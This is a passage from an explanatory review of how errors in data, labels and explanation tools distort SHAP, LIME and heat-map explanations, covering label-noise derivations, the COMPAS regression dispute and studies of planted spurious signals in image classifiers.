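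Two other studies also link imputation to errors in Shapley values. *Classification of datasets with imputed missing values* (2022) is useful because it compares models that predict well. It selected pairs of these models, one trained on well-filled data and one on badly filled data, and compared their Shapley values. According to Vo and colleagues, the badly filled data gave misleading importance figures in a simulation where the Shapley values should have been symmetric. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) considers datasets pooled from several sites, some of which never collected certain inputs. Filling in these blocks before computing Shapley values gave up to 3.1 times the squared error of methods that avoid imputation. The study proposes one of those methods, so others need to repeat the comparison.

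### Labels flipped at random

Wrong labels work differently because they change the black box itself. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that a case is positive, and suppose that each training label has a probability $\rho$ of being flipped. A positive case keeps its label with probability $1-\rho$, and a negative case becomes positive with probability $\rho$. The probability that the recorded label is positive is therefore

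$$(1-\rho)\,p(x) + \rho\,\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr) = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,p(x)$$

A more general form of this result, in which the flip rate may vary from case to case, comes from Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. A black box that fits the flipped labels perfectly outputs the right-hand side. Each bracket in the Shapley formula is a difference between two expected outputs, so the constant $\rho$ cancels and the factor remains:

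$$\phi_i(f) = (1-2\rho)\,\phi_i(p)$$

With 10% of the labels flipped, each input's share is 80% of its correct size. With 25% flipped it is half, and with 50% flipped it is zero. Below 50% the ranking of the inputs does not change, so a bar chart of the main reasons looks right except that the bars are too short. The same holds if positive labels flip at a constant rate $a$ and negative labels at a constant rate $b$, except that each share is multiplied by $1-a-b$.

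This noise can leave the black box's decisions unchanged. With a cut-off of 0.5, the formula puts a case above the cut-off exactly when its true probability is above 0.5. Menon and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier stays the same even when some cases are more likely to be mislabelled than others, as long as each case's chance of being mislabelled is below one half and does not depend on its true label. At other cut-offs, the noise can change decisions. With 10% of labels flipped, a doctor who treats everyone with an estimated risk above 0.2 will treat patients whose true risk is as low as 0.125.

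An engineer who knows $\rho$ can correct every share by dividing it by $1-2\rho$. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives a similar correction for a classifier's estimated probabilities. But people who know how many labels are wrong have usually found the problem already.

The derivation also assumes that the shares explain a probability and that the model fits perfectly. Many tools explain the log-odds instead, which shrink unevenly. With 10% of labels flipped, the log-odds shrink by more than half for a true probability of 0.99 but by about a fifth for 0.7. This can change the ranking of inputs. A perfect fit requires unlimited data. With limited data, every share also contains some random error, which does not shrink along with the real shares. If that error is about 0.02, two inputs with true shares of 0.10 and 0.06 are easy to tell apart.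 With 40% of the labels flipped, their shares fall to 0.020 and 0.012, and the random error may determine which ranks first.

### What happened when researchers flipped labels

Zhong, Jiang and Mottin (2023), in *On the Robustness of Post-hoc GNN Explainers to Label Noise*, tested this on graph neural networks. These networks take a graph as input, which is a set of linked points, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. They flipped between 5% and 100% of the training labels in four datasets and left the test labels unchanged. Two explanation methods, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, then marked the part of each graph that mattered most to the network. To score an explanation, they removed the marked part and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, which they call fidelity+. A large drop indicates a good explanation.

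Label noise that had little effect on the classifiers' accuracy still made the explanations worse. On a set of Twitter posts, one network was 63.5% accurate both with no labels changed and with 20% changed, but GNNExplainer's fidelity+ fell by 69%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that even minor label noise substantially harms the quality of explanations.

But fidelity+ is a difference between two of the network's outputs, so by the formula above it should shrink by the factor $1-2\rho$ even if the explainer marks exactly the right atoms. Once more than half of the labels are flipped, the network should learn the reversed labels, and fidelity+ should recover because it is measured on whichever class the network predicts. The table compares this expectation with the average of the published results for GNNExplainer on the three two-class datasets, with two types of network for each.

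| Labels flipped | Expected fall | Average fall in fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 8% |
| 10% | 20% | 27% |
| 15% | 30% | 40% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 25% | 50% | 57% |
| 50% | 100% | 89% |
| 75% | 50% | 53% |
| 100% | 0% | 5% rise |

Most of the measured damage is therefore what one would expect from a less confident network, even if the explainer marked the right places. Zhong and colleagues suspect something similar, noting that the networks still classified their example graphs correctly but with lower probabilities. The extra fall of 7 to 10 percentage points between 10% and 25% noise may be a real loss of quality, though six results per row are too few to be sure.

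PGExplainer does not fit the pattern as well. With one type of network on the two artificial datasets, its fidelity+ fell by more than 90% at 25% noise and never recovered, which uniform shrinkage can't explain. There is also direct evidence from one molecule, where PGExplainer missed a known toxic group when half of the labels were flipped but found it when all of them were. Flipping half the labels leaves the network nothing to learn, so this failure is weak evidence of what happens under milder noise.

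A companion measure, fidelity−, gave a misleading result. It measures how much the prediction changes when only the marked part remains, so lower is better. For one network trained on molecules, it improved from 0.425 to 0.098 when half the labels were flipped, because the network's outputs had become so uncertain that removing most of a molecule hardly changed them. Zhong and colleagues rightly reject the measure for this purpose.

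A more recent experiment can separate shrinkage from a change in the pattern. Khasanova and Tetko (2026), in *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*, trained a model to recognise molecules that cause mutations, flipped up to 50% of the labels, and compared five attribution methods. They rescaled each explanation to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so uniform shrinkage would not have affected the results. In comparisons involving two of the methods, Occlusion and Grad-CAM, the explanations still diverged more as the noise grew. This suggests that the noise changed which atoms those explanations emphasised as well as the size of the attribution values.

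The other three methods, including a version of SHAP, agreed closely with each other at every noise level. They rely on similar calculations and would probably agree about a bad model too, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels are sound. In one molecule that the researchers examined, all five methods still found the ring of atoms responsible for the toxicity after the model's AUC had fallen from 0.85 to 0.66, but they gave the ring less weight, and some of the weight had spread to a carbon atom outside it.

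Khasanova and Tetko report that agreement between explanation methods falls more sharply at an accuracy of around 0.65, which they call an "explainability cliff". The finding comes from one model and one dataset, and some pairs of methods agreed better at intermediate noise than at lower noise, so 0.65 should not be treated as a general safety limit.

Ordinary errors in real data may do less harm. *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features* compared explanations of two networks, one trained on labels from fixed chemical rules and the other on laboratory results, which contain experimental errors. The explanations were only slightly worse for the laboratory data and still agreed well with the known toxic groups. Nobody knows how many of the laboratory labels were wrong, but the result matches what the formula predicts for few, scattered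 errors.

### When the wrong labels cluster

All of these planted errors were random. Real errors often follow a pattern, which can change the ranking of the inputs. Human annotators, for instance, make more mistakes on difficult cases. Menon and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a model trained on such labels still ranks the cases correctly from lowest to highest risk, so its AUC can stay high. But the ranking of the inputs can still be wrong, because the noise compresses some parts of the risk scale more than others.

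Errors at a single clinic can do more damage. In an invented example, half of all patients have a certain symptom and half attend clinic B, independently of the symptom. The true probability of disease is 0.1 without the symptom and 0.3 with it, whichever clinic the patient attends. Clinic B wrongly records half of its healthy patients as ill. A black box that fits these records perfectly outputs 0.55 and 0.65 for clinic B's patients, and 0.1 and 0.3 for everyone else. For a clinic B patient who has the symptom, the shares are:

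| | Correct labels | Clinic B's errors included |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the symptom | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Share of the clinic | 0 | 0.19 |

The clinic, which has no connection with the disease, now counts for three times as much as the symptom. The explanation is faithful, since the black box does use the clinic this way. An engineer who sees the clinic at the top of the list has good reason to look at its records.

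The engineer gets that clue only because the clinic is one of the inputs. Suppose the designers left the clinic out but included age, and clinic B treats mostly older patients. The black box can then reproduce much of the clinic's error by predicting a higher risk for older people, and the explanation will list age as a main reason. Many diseases become more common with age, so the engineer would have little reason to question the explanation.

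## Faults that the explanation model adds

In the examples so far, the explanation model worked correctly and passed on an error already in the record or the black box. It can also introduce an error when the record, the black box and the prediction are all correct. The linear risk score from the last section, which adds 0.3 for each prior offence and subtracts 0.05 for each year of age, illustrates this.

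Suppose the engineers trained the score on a cleaned table but connected the explanation tool to the raw one, where staff had entered 999 for 2% of the ages. If the other 98% average 40, the average age in the background data is

$$0.98 \times 40 + 0.02 \times 999 = 59.18$$

The table shows the explanation for a 45-year-old with 2 prior offences.

| | Clean background | 2% of ages stored as 999 |
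|---|---|---|
| This person's score | −1.65 | −1.65 |
| Average score | −1.10 | −2.06 |
| Share of prior offences | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Share of age | −0.25 | +0.71 |

The score is the same in both columns, but being 45 counts slightly in the person's favour in the first column and is the main reason for an above-average score in the second. The sign flips in the same way for everyone between 40 and 59. About one bad entry in 190 is enough to turn this person's share positive.

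The explanation still has perfect fidelity, because the average score falls by 0.96 and the share of age rises by the same amount. One clue to the fault is that nearly everyone's share of age is positive, when a linear model's shares for an input should average about zero over people who resemble the background data. A black box built from decision trees would be less affected. If its training data contained no 999s, it would treat a 999 like the age of the oldest real people, and an extra 2% of 80-year-olds would barely change the average.

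### Altered copies that resemble no real case

Even after faulty values such as 999 are deleted from the data, LIME and SHAP create strange inputs as part of how they work. When SHAP replaces a value with one from a background case, the new value may not fit the rest of the record. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) gives the example of a 17-year-old with a doctorate. If a dataset stores each occupation as a separate yes-or-no column, LIME can also produce a person with two occupations or none. The black box was not trained on such people, so its outputs for them may be close to arbitrary, and the explanation depends on those outputs.

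Attribution methods for images usually replace a missing patch with a black square. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as containing a tumour. Blacking out patches away from the tumour changed the network's answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An attribution method would therefore count the covered patches as evidence of a tumour. Masking pushed the network's predictions towards "healthy" in general, a systematic distortion called missingness bias.

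Its usual measure compares how often the model predicts each class before and after the masking. If $p_c$ is the proportion of complete inputs that the model puts in class $c$, and $q_c$ is the proportion after masking, the bias is

$$\sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a network labels 50% of the complete scans and 90% of the masked scans "healthy", the bias is 0.37. If the proportions stay the same, the bias is zero. The measure can miss errors that cancel out, such as when masking makes the network label ten tumour scans "healthy" and ten healthy scans "tumour". It can also count a reasonable response as bias, because "healthy" may be the best guess when a black square covers the tumour.

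Engineers can retrain the black box on masked inputs or redesign it to accept gaps, but both are resource-intensive, and redesign can make the bias worse, as XGBoost's built-in support for missing values did on two of the three medical tables that Sridhar and colleagues tested. Their own method, MCal, leaves the black box unchanged and applies a small correction to its raw outputs, replacing $z$ with $Wz + b$. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete one. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias more than retraining did. LIME and SHAP also gave better explanations of the corrected brain-scan model, in that the patches they ranked highest preserved more of the model's confidence on their own.

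The correction makes the system harder to troubleshoot. The explanation now describes the black box and the correction together. Unless the hospital also uses the correction for its patients, the explanation describes a model that nobody is using. The correction is also a third fitted component for an engineer to check. Because its target is the black box's own prediction, it doesn't fix any mistakes in that prediction.

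### Inputs that move together

Another way to avoid impossible cases is to fill each gap with a value that fits the inputs already known, so that a 17-year-old is given a level of schooling typical of that age. When inputs are closely related, however, this method can give credit to an input the model doesn't use. In an invented example, a lender's model uses only income, and everyone in a given postcode has the same income level. An applicant's income raises the predicted risk by 0.20 above the average. If the tool fills gaps without regard to the other inputs, it assigns the whole 0.20 to income and zero to postcode, which describes the model accurately. If the tool takes the connection into account, the postcode reveals the income, so whichever input comes first gets the full 0.20 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each input 0.10. An engineer would then look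 for a postcode effect that the model doesn't have.

Researchers disagree about which version is better. Patel cites Aas and colleagues, who found that the usual independence assumption gives inaccurate Shapley values when inputs are related. Patel also cites Chen and colleagues, who treat the choice as one between being true to the model and being true to the data. Being true to the model seems more useful for debugging, since the engineer wants to know what the model does. But it requires the model's outputs for combinations like the 17-year-old with a doctorate. In a linear model those outputs cause no problem, because each input has the same effect everywhere. In a forest or a neural network they may have little to do with how the model treats real people.

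### Random sampling and the noise floor

LIME generates its altered copies at random, and SHAP's approximation usually tries only a random selection of the possible combinations of inputs. Running either method twice on the same case and black box therefore gives two different explanations. Patel measured the difference using a twelve-input random forest that predicts from 1994 American census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Patel ran each method several times on the forest's predictions for the same 120 people.

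The differences between runs were small. To put the two methods on one scale, Patel divided the attribution for age by the total size of all twelve attributions. This share typically changed by 0.09 percentage points for SHAP and 0.44 for LIME. The rankings of the inputs also agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Patel calls this variation between runs the noise floor, which takes only a few extra runs to measure. Patel recommends reporting it whenever someone claims that a change in the data or the software has altered an explanation. If the claimed effect is no larger than the noise floor, rerunning the method could have produced as large a difference.

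More computing also lowers the floor. LIME can use more copies, and SHAP could try all 4,096 combinations of the twelve inputs instead of the 1,500 that Patel used. But the floor may not include another source of variation. The SHAP runs compared each person with 40 background cases, apparently the same 40 every time, and a different 40 would have given somewhat different averages.

The choice of background sample matters most when the background data contain errors. If 2% of ages are stored as 999, a random sample of 40 cases has a 45% chance of containing none of them. Without one, age's share of the 45-year-old's score is near −0.25. With one, the sample's average age rises to about 64 and the share becomes +0.95. Two engineers could explain the same score with the same software and disagree about whether age raised or lowered it, and each would get very stable results when repeating the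 run with their own sample.

### How the data code an input

Engineers often group ages into bands before a model uses them, for reasons unrelated to explanations. Patel used the census forest to test how this affects the attribution for age. Patel trained the forest on exact ages and then, without retraining it, replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a band. The six versions used three, five or ten bands, which had either equal age ranges or roughly equal numbers of people. With three bands of equal width, everyone below 41.3 became 29.2. The table shows how far the attribution for age typically moved, as a multiple of each method's noise floor.

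| Age bands | SHAP | LIME | Predicted classes that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

SHAP's figure for age changed by more than its floor in every version, while LIME's did so clearly in only one and slightly in another. Ordinary testing would have revealed little of this, because the forest's AUC was 0.914 with exact ages and never fell below 0.909 with age bands. Depending on the version, 45% to 94% of people had an unusually large change in SHAP's figure for age but no change in their predicted class.

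Patel proves that SHAP gives the same explanation for the forest with banded ages as for the original forest when the person's age is the midpoint of their age band and the background cases' ages are midpoints too. With three equal bands, the forest scores a 40-year-old as if they were 29, and SHAP correctly gives the effect of being 29. The mistake is to read that number as the effect of being 40. An engineer therefore needs to know how the data were coded before interpreting the size of an attribution. Someone who only wants to know which inputs matter most is safer, because the three highest-ranked inputs typically stayed the same in all six versions.

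LIME's steadier figures are no reason to prefer it. Its noise floor is higher, so the same movement looks smaller relative to it. LIME also fits a straight line to outputs that now jump from one band to the next, and the line may smooth out the jumps. Patel could not separate these two explanations. The results come from one dataset, one input and one type of model, so the multiples in the table cannot be assumed to hold for other systems.

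The most useful result for troubleshooting is that LIME's own measure of quality barely changed when the ages were banded. This measure is a local $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in the black box's outputs that LIME's linear model reproduces near the case. The median was 0.545 with exact ages and between 0.543 and 0.545 in all six banded versions. With three equal bands, the median was 0.544 even though LIME's figure for age had moved by more than three times its noise floor, so someone watching only $R^2$ would have missed the change. The median rose to about 0.62 when Patel switched on LIME's default setting, which sorts numerical inputs into bands of its own. The linear model then fitted better, but it was explaining the outputs in terms of those bands.

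### Why high fidelity does not certify an explanation

A local $R^2$ of 0.54 is not high. In *Contextual Explanation Networks*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017) tested whether a nearly perfect fit would be more reassuring. Their black boxes were neural networks that recognised handwritten digits or judged whether film reviews were favourable. They used LIME to explain the networks' answers in terms of a second, simpler description of each image or review. These descriptions included shrunken images, word counts and lists of topics, according to *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (2018), a shorter paper by the same researchers. The researchers added random noise to the descriptions, while the networks still received the clean originals.

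LIME matched the networks' answers almost perfectly even when the descriptions were, in the researchers' words, essentially "pure noise". It also matched them when the researchers removed much of the description instead of adding noise. The noise had no connection with how a network reached its answer, so the weights in the noise-based explanations meant nothing.

This is less strange than it sounds. The constant term of LIME's linear model can match the black box's output for the case even if every other weight is zero. A regression with many inputs can also fit almost anything. When the $k$ inputs are pure noise and there are $n$ copies to fit, an ordinary regression has an average $R^2$ of

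$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

A shrunken image of 20 by 20 pixels has 400 inputs. Noise alone gives an average $R^2$ of 0.80 with 500 copies and 0.08 with 5,000. LIME gives distant copies little weight, so the effective number of copies can be far smaller than the number it generates. Capping the number of inputs in the explanation helps, but picking the best few out of hundreds of noisy inputs still makes the fit look better than it is. A fairer test would measure the fit on copies that LIME had not used.

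The experiment covers situations where the explanation and the black box use different descriptions of the same case. With ordinary tables of data, both usually work from the same record, so a bad value affects both. Al-Shedivat and colleagues were also promoting an alternative, a network that has to make its predictions through its own explanations. Its accuracy fell as the noise increased, which they count as an advantage because the drop warns the user. That is a fair point, but the user also gets worse predictions.

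An explanation model can fit the black box well on good data and still give the wrong reasons for its decisions. Suppose a lender's black box refuses every applicant below a certain income and approves the rest. Of the applicants below the cutoff, 95% live in the east of the city, and of those above it, 95% live in the west. The rule "refuse people from the east" agrees with the black box in 95% of cases but gives the wrong reason in all of them. An engineer could test the rule by submitting an application with a high income and an address in the east, and checking whether the black box refuses it.

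Rudin argues that if an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong and nobody can trust either model. The example shows that the explanations can be wrong more often than that, because how often the outputs agree doesn't limit how often the reasons are wrong. An engineer can still use an explanation without trusting it, as a suggestion of what to test, if they are able to run the test.

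### The dispute over ProPublica's model of COMPAS

Nobody outside the company could run that test on COMPAS, which has kept a well-known argument open since 2016. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, obtained the COMPAS scores of people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with court records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the logistic regression that ProPublica then fitted to data on 6,172 defendants. The regression estimated a defendant's chance of having received a medium or high score from their race, age, sex, prior offences, type of charge, and whether they went on to reoffend within two years. The coefficient for being Black was 0.477. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after allowing for the other factors.

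The 45% figure applies to one kind of defendant. In the published equation, a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, charged with a felony, who did not reoffend has a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, the chance is 25.9%, which is 45% higher. If both men have five prior offences, the chances are 45% for the white man and 57% for the Black man, which is only 26% higher.

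Rudin argues that the use of race in ProPublica's regression does not show that COMPAS uses race. The regression is an explanation model, since it learned from COMPAS's outputs. Age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so such a model could reproduce many of COMPAS's scores by using race in their place. Rudin and colleagues add that COMPAS appears to depend nonlinearly on age, and that ProPublica's conclusion about race fails because its regression assumed a linear dependence.

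The regression sorted age into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and did not assume a straight line, so that description does not quite fit it. But it treated everyone within a band as the same age, which is also a weakness. Rudin and colleagues estimate that the age component of the general score falls by about 0.8 points between 25 and 45, within a single band. The linear risk score, for example, does not use race and subtracts 0.05 for each year of age. If the Black defendants in the middle band averaged 32 and the white defendants 36, a regression of that score on only age band and race would show being Black adding 0.2. The objection therefore still holds in a weaker form. Whether it accounts for much of the 0.477 depends on how the ages of Black and white defendants differed within the bands, and refitting the regression with exact ages would help to show whether it does.

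Exact ages would not be enough, though, because the regression lacked most of the questionnaire. COMPAS also uses answers about subjects such as work, education and drug use, and any that differ between racial groups could affect the coefficient for race. ProPublica's reporters also matched people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found that 3.75% of the matches in a sample of 400 were wrong. At that rate, about 230 of the 6,172 defendants had somebody else's criminal record. Such errors usually weaken the measured effect of prior offences and can shift some of it to other inputs, including race. With so few wrong matches, the distortion was probably small.

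The claim that COMPAS depends nonlinearly on age is also an inference. Rudin and colleagues looked for people whose score should be the lowest possible for their age because they had no known criminal history before the current arrest. If COMPAS subtracted a fixed amount for each year of age, these people's raw scores would fall along a straight line, but they fell steeply for the young and more gently after about 33. About a hundred people determined the shape of this line. The method assumes that at most ages, at least one of them also had the lowest-risk answers to every other question, and the researchers had no data on the 22 questions about education, work and substance abuse. If hardly any 18-year-olds can give the lowest-risk answers about work, the line could bend even if the formula is linear. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their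 hypotheses.

ProPublica's defence is that its critics misread the purpose of the regression. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* says the regression was meant to identify a possible relationship between race and a person's score. On this reading, the regression summarises who gets high scores and does not describe the formula that produces them. Rudin herself suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions", which would remove much of the disagreement. But readers could reasonably take the statement that race was "quite predictive of a higher score" to mean that the software treated Black defendants differently because of their race.

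ProPublica's other main finding does not depend on the regression. Among people who did not reoffend, ProPublica found that 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) had a medium or high score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). A formula that does not include race could produce this gap. Rudin and colleagues report that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by the same standard. They argue that the debate should therefore address transparency first.

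equivant's *Response to ProPublica* calls the regressions misspecified and the conclusion of racial bias false. The company could have supported the first claim by publishing the formula, which would show whether race is an input and how the score depends on age. Publishing it would not settle whether the other inputs carry information about race. For example, the questionnaire asks how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage, and the answer may carry such information even if the formula omits race.

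## Do explanations reveal faults that were planted on purpose?

Nobody outside the company can check an explanation of COMPAS against its formula. Researchers who test explanation methods avoid this problem by planting a fault in a model, so they know what a good explanation should reveal. The experiments described here date from 2020 to 2023. Most used image classifiers or census-data models that are small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to larger systems.

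### Four faults in image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues planted four faults, covering all three categories in their classification of bugs, and tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, on most of them. The methods produced heat maps of images, which the researchers compared in pairs using structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

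To plant a spurious signal, the researchers pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network could then sort empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared heat maps from 15 explanation methods with two versions of the right answer. The strict version puts all the weight on the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and the other two scored below 0.1. The relaxed version weights the background by the heat map of the same scene without an animal, and scores against it ran from 0.78 to 0.98.

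The relaxed test is easier because part of the reference used for scoring comes from the method's own output. VarGrad, which measures how much a pixel's effect varies when noise is added to the image, had the best relaxed score (0.98) and one of the two worst strict scores (0.075). A high relaxed score means that adding the animal hardly changed the map. This is good evidence of the fault for someone who compares the maps with and without the animal, but the background may not stand out to someone looking at a single map.

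The results for wrong labels were worse. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. For training images with a wrong label, they compared the heat map with the one from a network trained on the same image with the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little sign of which labels were wrong.

Part of the reason may be that the network had not learned all the wrong labels. A network that ignored them and always gave the true answer would agree with 90% of the recorded labels, and this one had a training accuracy of 93.2%. If the researchers measured that against the recorded labels, the network had learned at least 32% of the wrong ones, but not necessarily many more. Where it had not learned the wrong label, its answer was correct and the explanation had no mistake to reveal. An engineer could find those labels more easily by listing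 the cases where the network disagrees with the recorded label.

Heat maps have a further weakness when the network has learned the wrong label. This network had one output, the probability $p$ of one of the two animals, and a gradient map shows how strongly each pixel affects that output without showing the direction. Since

$$|\nabla p| = |\nabla (1-p)|$$

the map for "bird" is identical to the map for "dog". A network that relies on the ears to call a dog a dog and a network that relies on the ears to call it a bird can produce the same picture. Random label noise also tends to shrink attributions without reordering them, as the earlier derivation showed, and a heat map scaled to its own brightest pixel hides the shrinkage.

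To imitate a coding bug, the researchers took VGG-16, a network trained on a large collection of photographs, and reset its weights to random values one layer at a time from the top down. Guided Backpropagation and several related methods gave almost the same map after the upper layers had lost everything they had learned. These methods trace the output back through the network and keep mainly the positive contributions at each layer. Sixt and colleagues had proved that the combined effect of many such steps approaches a matrix of the form $uv^\top$. For any signal $s$ arriving from the top layers,

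$$(uv^\top)s = u\,(v^\top s)$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the top layers can change the map's brightness but not its pattern. An engineer would see a sensible map even though part of the network was random. But such a network also gives wrong answers, and *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* points out that ordinary performance figures are enough to detect that.

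The last fault was unfamiliar input. The researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on general photographs, and compared the maps with those from a network trained on clothing. The maps often looked alike. The digit network's gradient maps had a similarity of 0.70 to the clothing network's, but the correlation between the two networks' rankings of the pixels by importance was only 0.001. The maps probably looked similar because both traced the outline of the garment, even though they ranked the individual pixels differently. A computer could detect the difference from the rankings, but only by comparing them with those of a second network trained on the right data, which an engineer dealing with unfamiliar inputs seldom has.

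### What 54 testers did with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the model's predicted breeds, and heat maps from one of three methods. Gradient maps show how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages these maps over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

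| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Learned the backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but overwhelmingly because they could see that its predictions named the wrong breed. The same was true of the model with a reset top layer and the model tested on unfamiliar breeds. The researchers acknowledge that this result may be specific to dogs, since people without expertise in a subject cannot check a model's answers so easily.

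Participants disagreed about the model that had learned the backgrounds. Most said the map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, yet some still recommended the model. The maps may have caused the lower ratings with two of the methods, but every group saw maps, so the study cannot show how people would have rated the same model without a map.

### When nobody knows what to look for

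In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew that the fault was in the background and could check whether the maps highlighted it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who lacks this knowledge. The engineer receives a network for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays, but nobody has told them that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

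They planted three signals in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal appeared in training only with one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a network had learned the signal, the researchers took images without it that the network did not already put in the marked class $j$, and added the signal to each. If $x^{+}$ is image $x$ with the signal added, the spurious score is

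$$\Pr\bigl[f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr]$$

A network counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for any of the planted signals, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all of them. This check is valuable because a planted signal makes a model faulty only if the model learns it.

Three comparisons then measured how useful the heat maps were. The known-signal measure compares the faulty network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The unknown-signal measure compares the faulty and sound networks' maps of an image with no tag, because an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at a tagged image. The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of a tagged image, and a high value means that the sound network looks guilty too. These are the results for gradient maps of the hand X-rays:

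| Measure | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Unknown signal (low is good) | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| False alarm (low is good) | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag moderately well but not the blur, which covers much of the image and has no edge or object to highlight.

The false alarms are more worrying, because an engineer who already suspected the tag could look at a sound network's map and conclude that the network was relying on it. The researchers compared the sound network's maps with the ideal tag-only map. The similarity was 0.56 for the hand X-rays, not far below the faulty network's 0.65, and 0.76 for the dog photographs, higher than the faulty network's 0.71.

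The middle row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the tag when it is unknown, but a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the faulty network's maps of untagged images did differ from the sound network's. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation, since two sound networks with different starting weights would also give different maps. In any case, the engineer has only one network and so cannot make this comparison, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag that the image doesn't contain.

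The study tested two other kinds of explanation. One was TCAV, in which a user collects images that share a concept, such as a hospital tag, and the method measures how strongly the network's internal representation of that concept affects its prediction of a class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than heat maps, but it failed to detect the blur. It also tests only concepts that the user has thought of. When the researchers tested only the medically relevant parts of the hand, the results for the faulty and sound networks were too similar to tell apart.

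The other kind ranks training images by their influence on a particular prediction. If the test image has a tag and the most influential training images all have tags too, the engineer has a strong clue, but again someone has to choose a tagged test image first. A common check on these rankings is the share of influential images that belong to the correct class. This share improved for the faulty networks, so the check could give false reassurance. The researchers also calculated influence on a simplified copy of the network, which might introduce errors of its own because its outputs had a correlation of only 0.87 with the original's.

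### Whether 200 people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a larger study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. This time there was also a control condition without explanations. Participants rated a dog breed classifier on the same scale from 1 to 5, with these medians:

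| Explanation | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no method was effective for people who had not been warned, and that only TCAV was effective for people who had been warned. The table supports this if "effective" means that people rejected the faulty model. But all three explanations did lower the unwarned participants' median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, and the researchers mark these differences as statistically significant.

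A lower rating is useful only if it is specific to the faulty model. The people who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3, so the images may only have made them more cautious. SmoothGrad and TCAV did better, since unwarned participants rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one. That difference might prompt a careful engineer to run another test, but it would probably not stop a company from releasing the model.

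### A reply from a trained classifier

People may fail to find a fault because the explanation contains no trace of it, or because they cannot recognise the trace. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, separated these possibilities by replacing the person with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, labelled as faulty or sound, then had it judge single explanations from the remaining 60 networks. The score is the proportion it gets right, and guessing gives 0.5.

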